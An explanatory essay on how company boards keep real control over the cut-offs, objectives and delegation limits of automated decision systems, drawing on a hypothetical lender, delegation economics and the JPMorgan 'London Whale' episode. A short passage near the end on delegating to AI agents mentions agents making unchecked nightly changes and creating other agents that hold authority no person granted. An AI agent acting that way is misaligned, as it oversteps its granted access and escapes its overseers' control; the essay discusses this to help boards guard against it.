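# How Boards Oversee the Standards Applied by Automated Decision Systems

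## Decision standards in automated systems and the board's place above them

An automated decision system is software that takes the facts of a case, such as a loan application or a customer's complaint, and returns a decision, a score or a recommendation. Banks use such systems to approve loans and measure risk, and AI developers follow a comparable procedure when they test whether a new model is safe to release. Every system applies a decision standard, which is the set of criteria it uses to evaluate cases, including its objective, thresholds, weights, exclusions and written rules. People choose these criteria, and in a company the board of directors, a group of roughly ten people elected by shareholders to oversee management, has the final authority to do so. Directors almost never see an individual case, and few of them could read the software. Their influence over the standard depends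 on whether the arrangements connecting their decisions to it let them change it or only record their approval.

A hypothetical lender will serve as a running example. It receives 200,000 applications a year and approves 60% of them, or 120,000. A statistical model predicts each applicant's probability of default within 12 months, and the system approves the application when that probability is below 8%.

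### What a decision standard contains

*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis et al., 2022), a guide from the Gradient Institute, describes how a bank might build an automated lending system. Developers run a learning algorithm over the records of customers who did and did not repay. This produces a model that estimates a new applicant's probability of repayment from their transaction history. The bank then chooses a rule for turning that probability into an approval or a refusal, to serve a business objective such as long-term profit.

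The objective is the part of the standard that people most easily overlook, because it can look like a technical detail. Caetano and colleagues recount the case of an algorithm that selected patients for a special care programme. Its designers wanted to find the sickest patients but lacked detailed medical measurements, so they trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that, at the same cost, Black patients were sicker than white patients, since poorer access to care had held down the spending on them. The system therefore passed over Black patients more often than white patients who were equally ill. A better prediction of cost would not have cured this. (The company behind the algorithm reproduced the finding but called the conclusion misleading, on the ground that it had never meant the cost score to be the only basis for selection.)

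Weights determine how much each input counts. A person sets them by hand in an old-fashioned scorecard, but in a learned model they result from the training data and the objective, so people set them only indirectly. Exclusions keep out certain cases or inputs. For example, the lender might refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever the model predicts, or bar the use of postcodes. The threshold, or cut-off, is the 8%. Together these settings fix the trade-off between two kinds of error, lending to people who default and refusing people who would have repaid.

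A language model, which reads and produces text, can apply a standard written in ordinary sentences. For example, a company might instruct the model to mark a complaint as urgent if the customer reports serious financial hardship. The word "serious" serves as the threshold, even though the rule contains no number. The company can change this standard without rewording the instruction, by replacing the model with one that applies "serious" more narrowly.

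A fault in a decision standard recurs in every case the standard covers, whereas a loan officer who misjudges one applicant harms only that applicant. In 2015, according to Caetano and colleagues, the Australian government began to match tax records against welfare records automatically and to raise debts against recipients who did not answer a letter. It calculated the debts by assuming that people earned their income evenly over the year, which officials already knew was often wrong. Correcting individual notices, however many, would have left this rule in place. The government later agreed to repay more than 750 million Australian dollars, pay compensation and cancel more than 1.7 billion in outstanding debts.

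A standard is also different from the accuracy of the model beneath it. Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right, and a useless model can score highly on it. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in judicial decisions, gives the example of a population in which fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, so a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Similarly, if 5% of the lender's applicants would default, a model that predicts everybody will repay would be 95% accurate, and the lender would approve all 200,000 applicants.

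US bank supervisors also draw this distinction. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. The guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative AI and deterministic rule-based software that doesn't use such theory, though the agencies expect a bank's own risk management to address whatever the guidance omits. The guidance therefore covers the lender's default model but not a hard-coded list of exclusions or the instructions to a language model, so directors who hear only about "models" in this sense will hear about only part of the standard.

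### Why a cut-off is a value judgement

The arithmetic behind a cut-off is short. Let *p* be an applicant's probability of default, *L* the lender's loss on a default and *G* its gain on a loan that the borrower repays. Approving the applicant costs *pL* on average. Refusing costs (1 − *p*)*G*, the profit that the lender gives up. Approval is the cheaper course as long as *pL* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*G*, which means as long as *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the cut-off is 8%, then *L*/*G* is 0.92 divided by 0.08, or 11.5. The lender is treating one default as being as bad as the loss of 11.5 good loans, whether or not anyone there has ever worked out the figure. A cut-off of 6% would imply a ratio of 15.7, and one of 10% a ratio of 9. (The formula assumes that every default costs the same and every good loan earns the same. Real loans differ in size, so 11.5 is at best an average.)

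*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to a system that decides whether to keep each donated kidney in the ordinary allocation sequence or route it outside the sequence. If wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence has a weight of 1 and wrongly removing it has a weight of β, the best cut-off is 1/(1 + β). The paper tests values of β from 0.1 to 9, which move the cut-off from about 91% down to 10%. The cut-off can move this far without any change in the predictions, because it depends only on the relative weight of the two mistakes.

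Organisations seldom choose their cut-offs this way. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that medical researchers derived the best threshold in 1975 for cases where the probabilities and patient utilities are known, but that practitioners have generally not used it. Many systems use 50% instead, which the paper describes as a convention with no clear principle behind it. For the lender, using 50% would imply that a default costs no more than one lost good loan.

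Moving the cut-off shifts losses from some people to others. Suppose that 10,000 of the lender's approved applicants each year have predicted default probabilities between 6% and 8%, with an average of 7%, and that the model is well calibrated, so about 7% of them default. If the lender lowers the cut-off to 6%, approvals fall from 120,000 to 110,000, or 55% of applications. The lender avoids 700 defaults but turns away 9,300 people who would have repaid. At a ratio of 11.5 good loans to one default, the change is a mistake, because avoiding 700 defaults is worth only 8,050 good loans. A director who puts the ratio at 15 would value the avoided defaults at 10,500 good loans and support the change.

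Both sums count only the lender's money. They omit the harm refusal does to the 9,300, some of whom will go without credit or borrow elsewhere on worse terms, and the effect of default on the other 700 and their households. Even for a business that exists to make a profit, deciding that only the lender's profit counts is a value judgement. Once that is decided, the credit department can estimate *L* and *G* from the accounts, and the cut-off follows without further value judgement. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) finds a similar hidden choice in the use of accuracy as a measure, since accuracy treats all errors as equally serious. In criminal sentencing that would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release, which few legal systems would accept.

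Using a single cut-off for everyone is also a choice. *Man and machine* asks whether courts should use a lower cut-off for violent crimes, which would catch more true reoffenders but also raise more false alarms. The lender likewise has to decide whether large and small loans should have different cut-offs.

A company also sets a threshold for the system as a whole, which is the level of performance it requires before putting the system into use. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) argues that whoever sets this level is deciding how much harm is tolerable. The European Union's AI Act requires appropriate accuracy but, according to the paper, leaves open how a developer should make that decision. An AI company that releases a model only if it passes certain safety tests has set such a threshold, which involves a trade-off between the public's interests and other interests.

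### What boards decide and what they delegate

If the cut-off involves a judgement about whose losses matter, it may deserve the attention of the board, which answers for the company as a whole. Boards have little time to give it. Boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed companies, met 7.1 times on average in 2025, down from 8.1 in 2015, according to the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2025), which counts telephone meetings. About a third met five times or fewer. Directors also receive little information between meetings. In Corporate Board Member's survey *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), 53% of directors said they did not often receive real-time data.

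At that pace, the invented lender would receive about 28,000 applications between one board meeting and the next. Giving each application one minute would take a board more than 3,300 hours a year, so a board cannot in practice govern individual cases. It can govern standards, because a vote on the cut-off takes one agenda item and, on the figures above, changes the outcome for 10,000 applicants a year.

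Boards delegate most of their work, part of it to committees of directors. Spencer Stuart counted an average of 4.1 committees per board. Audit committees met 8.1 times on average, somewhat more often than full boards. Only 11% of boards had a separate risk committee, and most of those were at financial companies. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that nearly half of the boards of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, have assigned AI oversight to a particular committee, such as the audit or governance committee. A committee that oversees automated systems will often have to deal with the company's accounts or director nominations at the same meeting.

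Management does the larger part of a company's decision-making. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) is the classic account of how this work is divided between management and the board. It breaks any decision into four steps: initiation (proposing a course of action), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring the results and rewarding or penalising those responsible). Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation decision management, and ratification and monitoring decision control.

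Fama and Jensen start from the fact that managers of a large company do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, so if left alone they may serve themselves at the shareholders' expense. The shareholders cannot make the decisions themselves, because there are too many of them and the relevant knowledge is scattered among employees and hard to pass on. Fama and Jensen observe that companies, large partnerships and nonprofits solve this problem by leaving decision management with the people who have the knowledge and giving decision control to somebody else, so that nobody has exclusive rights over both for the same decision. The board is at the top of this structure. It delegates most decision management and much decision control, but keeps the right to ratify and monitor major policies and to hire, dismiss and pay the top managers.

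At the lender, the credit department would propose the 8% cut-off, the board would ratify it, engineers would enter it into the system, and the board would later examine default rates and refusals. Two features of companies today make this division of work harder. The first is that boards now include few managers. Fama and Jensen expected a large company's board to include several of its top managers, since they know the business and can report on one another. By Spencer Stuart's count, 65% of S&P 500 boards now have only one director who is not independent. Independence may make directors more willing to object, but it also makes them rely more on the papers management prepares.

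The other strain comes from the technology. Without automation, Caetano and colleagues explain, authority runs from the board to management and then to front-line staff, who follow the rules and use discretion where the rules are silent. With automation, it runs from management to developers and then to machines, and a learning system both generates the detailed rules and executes them. In Fama and Jensen's terms, part of the initiation now happens during implementation. Nobody drafts the learned rules as a proposal for the board to ratify. The board can still ratify the objective, the cut-off, the exclusions and the tests the system must pass. Caetano and colleagues add that managers are often unused to stating objectives as precisely as such systems need, and that automation removes the front-line discretion that used to soften badly drawn rules.

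### Real and nominal oversight

Advice to directors tends to focus on process. Holly Gregory, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, includes the company's use of AI in the board's general duty to oversee the authority it has delegated. *AI and Board Governance* (2023), from the US directors' association NACD, tells boards that AI risk involves difficult trade-offs and advises them to check that management has a governance framework with accountability and controls. This advice is sensible, but the lender's directors could follow all of it and never learn that the cut-off is 8% or that it counts one default as equal to 11.5 good loans.

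Oversight is real if the board's information and decisions can change the standard in force, and nominal otherwise. Suppose the lender's board approves a policy of "prudent lending" every year while the credit department sets the cut-off. If the directors rejected the policy, the system would still approve applicants below 8%, so their oversight of the cut-off is nominal, however long they discuss it. Suppose instead that the directors see figures for the group between 6% and 8%, vote to lower the cut-off to 6%, and the system begins to refuse that group the following month. This oversight is real, and it would be equally real if they had seen the same figures and kept 8%, provided that a vote for 6% would have taken effect.

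A record of unanimous approvals shows little about whether a board controls decisions or only approves them, because managers who expect it to refuse a weak proposal may never bring one. Economists draw a similar distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A board nearly always has formal authority.

Boards try to secure the second through four mechanisms. Written delegation limits state what management may decide or change without going back to the board, such as how far it may move the cut-off. Control over measurements determines who may change the definitions and data behind a limit, such as how late a payment must be before it counts as a default. Escalation procedures require someone to refer a matter to a higher level within a set time after a specified event occurs or a measure reaches a specified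 value. Periodic reviews let directors ask whether the company follows the standard, whether it still works and whether they would choose it again.

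## Written delegation limits

Companies commonly set delegation limits in two documents. A schedule of reserved matters lists the decisions the board keeps for itself, and a second document sets out what particular managers may do. Many of these documents deal mainly with money, such as the largest contract a manager may sign. A delegation over an automated system has to cover more, because managers can alter a decision standard by changing a number, a model, a written instruction or a supplier.

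The hypothetical lender might adopt the following delegation, starting from the 8% cut-off that its board has approved.

| Clause | The lender's version |
|---|---|
| Reserved matters | The objective, the exclusions, this delegation, and any cut-off outside the range below |
| Named delegate | The chief credit officer |
| Permitted use | Approving or refusing personal loans |
| Range | A cut-off between 7% and 9% |
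| Single change | At most 0.5 points in any quarter |
| Cumulative change | All changes other than the cut-off may together alter at most 1% of decisions, compared with the version the board last approved |
| Sub-delegation | None, whether to staff, vendors or AI agents, without the board's written consent |
| Evidence | A rerun of the last quarter's applications, checked by someone outside the credit department |
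| Expiry | After 12 months, when the cut-off returns to 8% unless the board votes otherwise |

### What the clauses do

The reserved matters include the delegation itself, since management could otherwise widen its own limits. *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2020), a schedule from the Welsh mortgage lender Monmouthshire Building Society, includes approval of the delegated levels of authority. Regulators sometimes decide some of the reserved matters. The Reserve Bank of India (2026) issued directions in July, effective 1 October, for payments banks, which take deposits but do not lend. An appendix lists the policies that need the board's approval and shows which approvals can be delegated. The board must itself approve policies on investments, cyber security and information technology, but it may delegate approval of the policy on issuing debit cards to a committee.

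The lender's board keeps control of the objective and the exclusions because these determine whose losses count. US law similarly limits what the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors can delegate. According to the Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Delegation of Authority* (2022), the governors may delegate any function except rulemaking and those that mainly concern monetary and credit policy, so staff can apply existing rules to a particular bank. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whether to use an automated system at all is also a question for the board, because it is part of the company's strategy.

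The delegation names a specific office, because a board that delegates to "management" has no particular person to question when the cut-off changes. The FDIC's *Delegations of Authority* (2024), which cover filings with the US deposit insurer, use a grid to show whether the board has kept the decision on each type of filing and, if not, which rank of official may make it, from division director down to case manager. Other columns show where the legal or consumer protection division must also agree. The Federal Reserve's delegation rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), also assign functions to particular offices, such as the General Counsel, and include a section on the board's review of delegated actions.

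The permitted-use clause is there because a model can stay within every numerical limit and still make poor predictions when used for a new purpose. The lender's model was trained on personal loans. If the credit department started using it for small businesses, the cut-off could stay at 8% while the model's predictions became unreliable.

The range should follow from the lender's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the board has said in measurable terms that it will accept. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2022) requires boards to ensure that a bank's credit risk appetite framework sets out the delegated powers. If the lender's directors had said they would accept defaults on at most 3% of loans a year, the credit department could work out which cut-offs meet that limit.

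To satisfy the evidence clause, the department runs the last quarter's 50,000 applications through the current and proposed versions and lists every application on which they disagree. This shows who would gain or lose before the change takes effect. It cannot show whether the newly approved applicants would repay, because the lender has been refusing people like them and has no record of their repayments. The evidence for raising a cut-off is therefore weaker than for lowering one, and a board could reasonably give managers less freedom to raise the cut-off above 8% than to lower it.

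Expiry dates are less common than reviews. EY's *Loan Origination and Monitoring Insights* (2020), a consultancy's summary of European lending guidelines, advises banks to set time limits on decision-makers' powers "if relevant". VersaBank's *Mandate of the Risk Oversight Committee* (2026) requires the Canadian bank's committee to review its risk appetite framework at least once a year. A duty to review is weaker than an expiry date because the old authority continues if the review is late. Once an authority expires, the manager can't change anything until the board votes. The lender's delegation also returns the cut-off to 8% on expiry, because a manager who had already reached 9% would otherwise lose little by letting the authority lapse.

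### How small changes add up

A limit on single changes gives little protection without the others. If the lender's delegation contained only that clause, the chief credit officer could raise the cut-off by half a point each quarter, taking it from 8% to 10% within a year. Each change would comply, but the board would never have considered the 10% cut-off. The lender would then treat 9 good loans as equal to one default, down from 11.5.

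Suppose 10,000 applicants a year have predicted default probabilities between 8% and 10%, with an average of 9%. Approving them produces 9,100 good loans and 900 defaults. At the board's ratio, those defaults cancel out the benefit of 10,350 good loans, so the change results in a net loss equivalent to 1,250 good loans a year.

A range of 7–9% stops the third increase, which would take the cut-off to 9.5%. The range has to be written in fixed figures, because one defined as "within one point of the current cut-off" would rise with every increase. A limit of one point in any 12 months would also fail, since the cut-off could reach 11% after three years.

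The limit on single changes is still useful alongside the range because it prevents a jump from 7% to 9% in a day and leaves some time for the effects of one change to appear before the next. But the model predicts default within 12 months, so even at one increase a quarter, the chief credit officer could make all four before the lender had complete results for the first.

Changes to the model or its instructions add up in the same way. Twelve updates that each alter 0.5% of decisions could together alter up to 6%, yet each would pass a test against the version before it. The lender's cumulative clause therefore requires a comparison with the version the board last approved.

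### How much discretion to give

Since 1977, economists have studied how wide a range of choices a principal should allow an agent. Bengt Holmström began with a principal who has the right to decide and an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent for choosing well and can only restrict the choices. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the results that followed. Holmström proved that the best restriction is an interval when every circumstance is equally likely, losses grow with the square of the error, and the agent's preference differs from the principal's by a constant. Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that an interval is still best if the difference varies a little with the circumstances, but that a choice between two actions is better if it varies a lot. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives more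 general conditions for an interval to be best, which hold when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

In Holmström's case, let *θ* be the action the board would choose if it knew everything the manager knows. *θ* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager prefers *θ* + *b*. The board's loss from an action *a* is (*a* − *θ*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

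With full discretion the manager always chooses *θ* + *b*, and the board's loss is always *b*². If the board instead fixes one action in advance, the best is 1/2, and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. Now suppose that the board sets a cap *c*. The manager chooses *θ* + *b* when this is below *c*, and otherwise chooses *c*. The loss is *b*² for every *θ* below *c* − *b*, and (*c* − *θ*)² for every *θ* above it. Averaging over all values of *θ* gives

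*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [(1 − *c*)³ + *b*³]/3.

As the cap rises, this loss changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)². The rate is negative for low caps, positive for high ones and zero at *c* = 1 − *b*, which is therefore the best cap. With that cap, the loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3. This formula holds for *b* up to 1/2, where the cap is also 1/2 and binds in every case, so the manager has no discretion.

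The cap binds whenever *θ* is above 1 − 2*b*, and the average *θ* in those cases is 1 − *b*. The board therefore sets the cap at the action it would take if it knew only that *θ* was above 1 − 2*b*. Ball and Gao give a more general form of this condition.

| Manager's bias *b* | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with one fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
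| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |

Suppose the lender's right cut-off could be anywhere from 6% to 10%, depending on the economy, and the chief credit officer's bonus rises with the number of loans, so the officer always wants a cut-off one point higher than the board would. One point is a quarter of the four-point span, so *b* is 0.25 and the best cap is 9%, the top of the lender's range. The 7% floor serves no purpose in this model, because the officer would never want to go below 7%. A board that wants a floor needs another reason for it, such as concern for the people a lower cut-off would exclude.

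The model does not support tight limits when *b* = 0.1. The best cap removes only 13% of the loss under full discretion, and setting it somewhat too low cancels that gain or makes the loss worse. With a cap of 0.8 the loss is 0.0100, the same as with no limit, and with a cap of 0.7 it is 0.0153. For *b* = 0.4, the best cap more than halves the loss under full discretion but is only 10% better than one fixed action. A manager whose aims are close to the board's therefore needs little restriction, while one with very different aims should have hardly any discretion.

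The board's loss rises if it either underestimates or overestimates the manager's bias. If it gives a manager with a bias of 0.4 the cap that suits 0.1, it loses 0.1017, more than it would lose by fixing the action in advance. If it gives a manager with a bias of 0.1 the cap that suits 0.4, it loses 0.0267, about three times the loss under the right cap. Directors therefore need some estimate of how far the manager's aims differ from theirs before they choose a limit, and the terms of the manager's bonus are a good place to look for one.

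### Where the model breaks down

The result depends heavily on every circumstance being equally likely. Jia (2026) gives a counterexample in *Random Cap*. Suppose the right action is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the manager wants 0.1 more in each case. If the board permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the manager makes the right choice both times, because a manager who wants 0.5 prefers 0.4 to 0.9. Even the best cap, 0.9, lets the manager choose 0.5 in the low case, for an average loss of 0.005. Similarly, a lender whose conditions alternate between ordinary years and recessions might permit only two cut-offs, which would rule out small moves in the manager's favour.

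A board may also have no idea which circumstances are likely. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, study a principal in this position who wants to minimize the worst possible loss. Full discretion guarantees a loss of no more than *b*². They show that for *b* up to 1/2, no fixed set of permitted actions has a better guarantee, because any set that lets the manager respond to circumstances exposes the principal to the full bias in some circumstances. Choosing the permitted set by lottery improves the guarantee, from 1/4 to 3/16 in their example with *b* = 1/2, but it is hard to imagine a board doing that. A cap therefore lowers the average loss for a board that knows roughly what to expect, but it should not be relied on to reduce the worst possible loss.

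Simple limits can still be best when a board is unsure of a manager's preferences. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, find that for a single decision, a principal who doesn't know the agent's preferences and guards against the worst case should still let the agent choose within an interval. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* concludes that a principal who is sufficiently averse to large losses should give all agents the same cap. However, Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, show that giving better-aligned agents more discretion can be wrong when their biases differ only slightly and only a finite number of circumstances can arise.

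The simple model also has only one decision, whereas a lender might have separate cut-offs for small and large loans. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) shows that linking such decisions can be better than limiting each separately. Suppose the manager's bias is the same for both cut-offs and is above 1/2, so that separate limits would leave no discretion. The board should then fix the sum of the two cut-offs and let the manager choose the difference. The bias cancels out of the difference, so the manager chooses the difference the board would want. If the two decisions are independent, this halves the board's loss, from 1/6 to 1/12. For biases below 1/2, the best arrangement is more complicated than a limit on the sum.

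All these models also assume that the manager cannot step outside the permitted set. In a company, this is true only if the software blocks changes outside that set or somebody checks for them. The simple model assumes that the manager learns *θ* without effort. Ball and Gao drop that assumption and find that a manager with little control over a decision has little reason to investigate it. A credit department that knows the cut-off will stay near 8% whatever it discovers may stop looking for evidence that 8% is wrong.

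### Delegating to vendors and AI agents

If the chief credit officer wants to delegate part of the authority, the board has to decide whether it would have chosen the same recipient. The Reserve Bank of India treats the use of outsiders as more serious than many internal matters. A payments bank's board may let a committee approve the policy on opening and closing branches, but it must itself approve the policy on business correspondents, the outside agents who serve customers on the bank's behalf. The board must also approve the outsourcing policy, although a committee may handle some of the details.

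A vendor can gain authority over a standard without anyone intending to give it. Suppose the lender buys its model for predicting defaults, and 5% of applications, or 10,000 a year, omit the applicant's income. The vendor's software might treat a missing income as average or as zero, and this preset could decide thousands of cases. Nobody at the lender chose the preset, and a delegation limited to the cut-off does not cover it. The contract would have to give the lender a list of such settings, notice before each update and the right to keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

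If the chief credit officer lets an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little human direction) tune the lending system, it could make small changes every night, too many for anyone to examine one by one. A written instruction to keep the cut-off between 7% and 9% would work only if the agent followed it. The lender would have firmer control if the software that stores the cut-off rejected any value outside that range, whether a person or an agent submitted it.

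Agents may also pass authority on. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) discusses economist Tyler Cowen's observation that AI agents can create other agents without a human telling them to. Fagan is concerned with who would own the new agents, but they would also hold authority that no person had granted, which matters to a board. The lender can guard against this by giving each agent its own access rights and no power to issue rights to others. Fagan also suggests that owners could use machines to monitor automated routines. If the lender did so, the chief credit officer should not control both the agent that sets the cut-off and the agent that checks it, for the same reason that Fama and Jensen would not let one manager both propose and ratify a decision.

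### Ways around a limit

Vague wording is the simplest way for a limit to fail. The Reserve Bank of India's directions let a committee review policies while the board approves "only material amendments thereto". The Reserve Bank's April draft for local area banks would have required the board to define material amendments "to the extent feasible", but the corresponding paragraph of the final directions for payments banks has no such requirement. If the lender's board reserved "material changes to lending policy" for itself, the credit department could sincerely regard a half-point change in the cut-off as routine. A numerical limit, such as 1% of decisions, leaves less room for this, though managers can then design changes that each alter 0.9%, which the cumulative clause is meant to catch.

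A limit can also be precise and apply to the wrong thing. Suppose that the board, instead of limiting the cut-off, required the average predicted default rate on approved loans to stay at or below 3%, and that the 120,000 loans now approved are exactly at that average. The department could market small loans to very safe customers and add 20,000 with a default probability of 1%. This would make room for about 6,700 loans with a probability of 9%, all of which the 8% cut-off would have refused, and the average would still be 3%. A limit on the approval rate has a similar defect. In a recession everyone's predicted risk rises, and the lender could keep approving 60% of applicants only by raising the cut-off. (Even a limit on the cut-off itself holds only while the lender goes on measuring default in the same way.)

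Exceptions are harder to deal with, because every lender needs some. A model may have no data on an applicant's new job, and a loan officer who knows about it should be able to override a refusal. Suppose officers approve 300 such applicants in one year, 2,000 the next and 10,000 the year after. If those 10,000 are all the applicants between 8% and 10%, the lender's cut-off is now 10%, though every report to the board still gives it as 8%. The delegation could allow exceptions for up to 1% of approvals, or 1,200 a year, and require the board to decide beyond that whether to change the standard or enforce it.

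The wording of an instruction can contain part of a standard, though directors would not think to look there. For example, a company might instruct a language model to mark complaints as urgent if the customer reports serious financial hardship. An engineer might add "such as eviction or loss of a job" to make the instruction clearer, and the model might then stop marking complaints from customers who are skipping meals to keep up their payments. Under a delegation that lists only numerical settings, this would count as an ordinary edit because no threshold has changed. The company could detect the difference by running old complaints through both versions. Language models sometimes give different answers to the same case, so the company should also run the old version twice to learn how many decisions change without any edit.

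### The cost of waiting for the board

Managers often object that limits like these slow down useful changes. When the European Banking Authority (EBA) drafted its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, which it says cover automated models, it proposed limits on the time and number of delegated credit approvals. One respondent to the consultation asked the EBA to remove these limits, arguing that the number of delegated decisions is not correlated with the risk a bank takes. This is a fair point about volume, but a weaker argument against limits on changes to the standard, because one such change affects thousands of decisions.

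How much a delay matters depends on the circumstances. A board that meets seven times a year meets about every 52 days. If the director who values a default at 15 good loans is right, lowering the cut-off from 8% to 6% is worth 1,200 good loans a year, and waiting 52 days for the vote loses the equivalent of about 170. In a sudden recession, the delay would matter much more. If a quarter of the applicants between 6% and 8% began to default, about 1,400 applicants in that range would be approved before the meeting, and about 350 of them would default.

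Economic theory gives the objection some support. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) reports Dessein's 2002 result that full delegation is better than letting the agent propose and the principal only accept or fall back on a fixed alternative, unless their interests conflict extremely. A manager who controls the proposal can ask for the most that the board will still prefer to the status quo. If directors can only approve or reject proposals, reserving every change to the cut-off for the lender's board could therefore leave the board worse off than letting the chief credit officer set the cut-off freely. A range avoids this because the officer can act within it without first seeking approval.

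For emergencies, the board could let the chief credit officer tighten the standard immediately by lowering the cut-off below 7%, with the change lapsing at the next meeting unless the directors confirm it. The officer should have no emergency power to raise the cut-off, because an officer whose bonus grows with lending is more likely to loosen the standard needlessly than to tighten it needlessly. If the bonus depended on avoiding defaults, the board would have more reason to worry about needless tightening. The change should lapse automatically because much of the harm from an overcautious cut-off falls on rejected applicants, who do not appear in the lender's default figures.

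## Who may change the measurements behind a limit

A limit consists of a number and a method of measuring what it applies to. Boards tend to protect the number from changes, but if the managers bound by the limit can change the measurement, they can meet the limit without changing their conduct.

Suppose the hypothetical lender's board limits defaults to 3% of loans a year, and the lender counts a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late. One year, 4,320 of its 120,000 loans reach that point, or 3.6%. The credit department could respond by refusing more applicants. It could also argue that 90 days is too strict, because a third of these borrowers catch up before 180 days. If it started counting defaults at 180 days instead, the total would fall to 2,880, or 2.4%, which is within the limit, even though the borrowers would owe the same amount as before.

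The new definition would also change who passes the cut-off. Engineers would retrain the model to predict 180-day defaults, and if a third of late payers catch up at every level of risk, every predicted probability would fall by a third. An applicant who used to score just under 12% would now score just under 8% and get a loan. The cut-off would have to fall to about 5.3% to keep approving the same people, but it would still be 8%, in the middle of the range the board allows. The cumulative clause in the lender's delegation would apply, since the retrained model would alter far more than 1% of decisions, but only if somebody treated the new definition as a change to the system.

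The same sequence occurs in real companies. Exposure passes a limit, the people responsible criticise the measurement, and the company adopts a new model or assumption that gives a lower figure. The breach ends even though the exposure hasn't changed, and managers may then take on more. If the new measurement multiplies every reading by *k* and the limit stays at *M*, they can hold as much as *M*/*k* on the old measurement, so a model that halves the readings doubles the exposure allowed. To keep the limit as strict as before, the board would have to lower it to *kM*.

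### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) documents this sequence almost day by day. The Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office's London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will fail to repay their debts. In the first quarter of 2012, they increased the portfolio's net face value from $51 billion to $157 billion. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year, and the press called the trader who ran it the "London Whale".

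One of the office's limits applied to value-at-risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under ordinary market conditions. JPMorgan calculated it by averaging the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days, according to the bank's lead federal examiner. If daily results follow a bell curve, the average loss on the worst eighth of days is almost exactly the loss that a portfolio exceeds on 5% of days. A VaR of $95 million therefore means the bank should expect to lose more than $95 million on 12 or 13 days a year. It doesn't show how much more, and it is based on the assumption that the coming months will resemble the past year.

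The office's VaR limit was $95 million and the whole bank's was $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer set the bankwide limits and regularly discussed them with the board's Risk Policy Committee. Ina Drew, who ran the office, could approve changes to its limit. The written rules required a unit that broke a limit to reduce its exposure immediately unless the people responsible for the limit granted a one-off approval. Dimon told the subcommittee that a breach was meant to lead to a conversation.

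On 9 January, the office's VaR was $88 million and the bank's was $123 million. A week later both exceeded their limits, and the bank's VaR stayed above its limit for four days. The office's new chief risk officer, Irvin Goldman, wrote to John Hogan, the bank's chief risk officer, that traders were taking offsetting positions. "Most importantly", he added, a new model would cut the portfolio's VaR by 44%. On 23 January, Dimon and Hogan approved an increase in the bankwide limit to $140 million until the end of the month, when the bank expected to have the new model. Drew raised the office's limit to $105 million, and within days the office exceeded that too.

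The bank's reviewers approved the new model on 30 January, and the bank applied it from 27 January. The office's VaR for 27 January was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. The subcommittee found no significant step the bank had taken to reduce VaR other than changing the model.

Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders, had built the VaR model, though he had never designed one before. His supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, was in charge of the trading. In December, Martin-Artajo had sent Drew a plan to cut the office's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion. He expected $7 billion of the cut to come from model changes. During the breach, he told Hagan to "keep the pressure on" the bank's model reviewers.

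The reviewers belonged to the bank's risk division, which was separate from the office. They found mathematical and operational problems and asked for plans to fix them, but set no deadlines, and the office never carried out the plans. Hagan ran the model himself, entering data into spreadsheets by hand, often for hours a day. The bank later found calculation errors, one of which had probably halved the model's measure of volatility. Hagan had expected his model to give higher figures than the old one, but it gave lower ones. He told the subcommittee that he did not know exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old model.

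Someone at the bank had recommended lowering the office's limit to $70 million when the new model came in, but the limit stayed at $95 million. Drew explained that "everything can't happen at once". Because the new model halved the readings, a limit of $95 million allowed as much risk as $190 million had on the old model, and even $70 million would have allowed as much as $140 million had. A week earlier, Dimon and Hogan had knowingly raised the bank's limit by 12%, but the new model in effect doubled the office's limit without anyone having to approve an increase.

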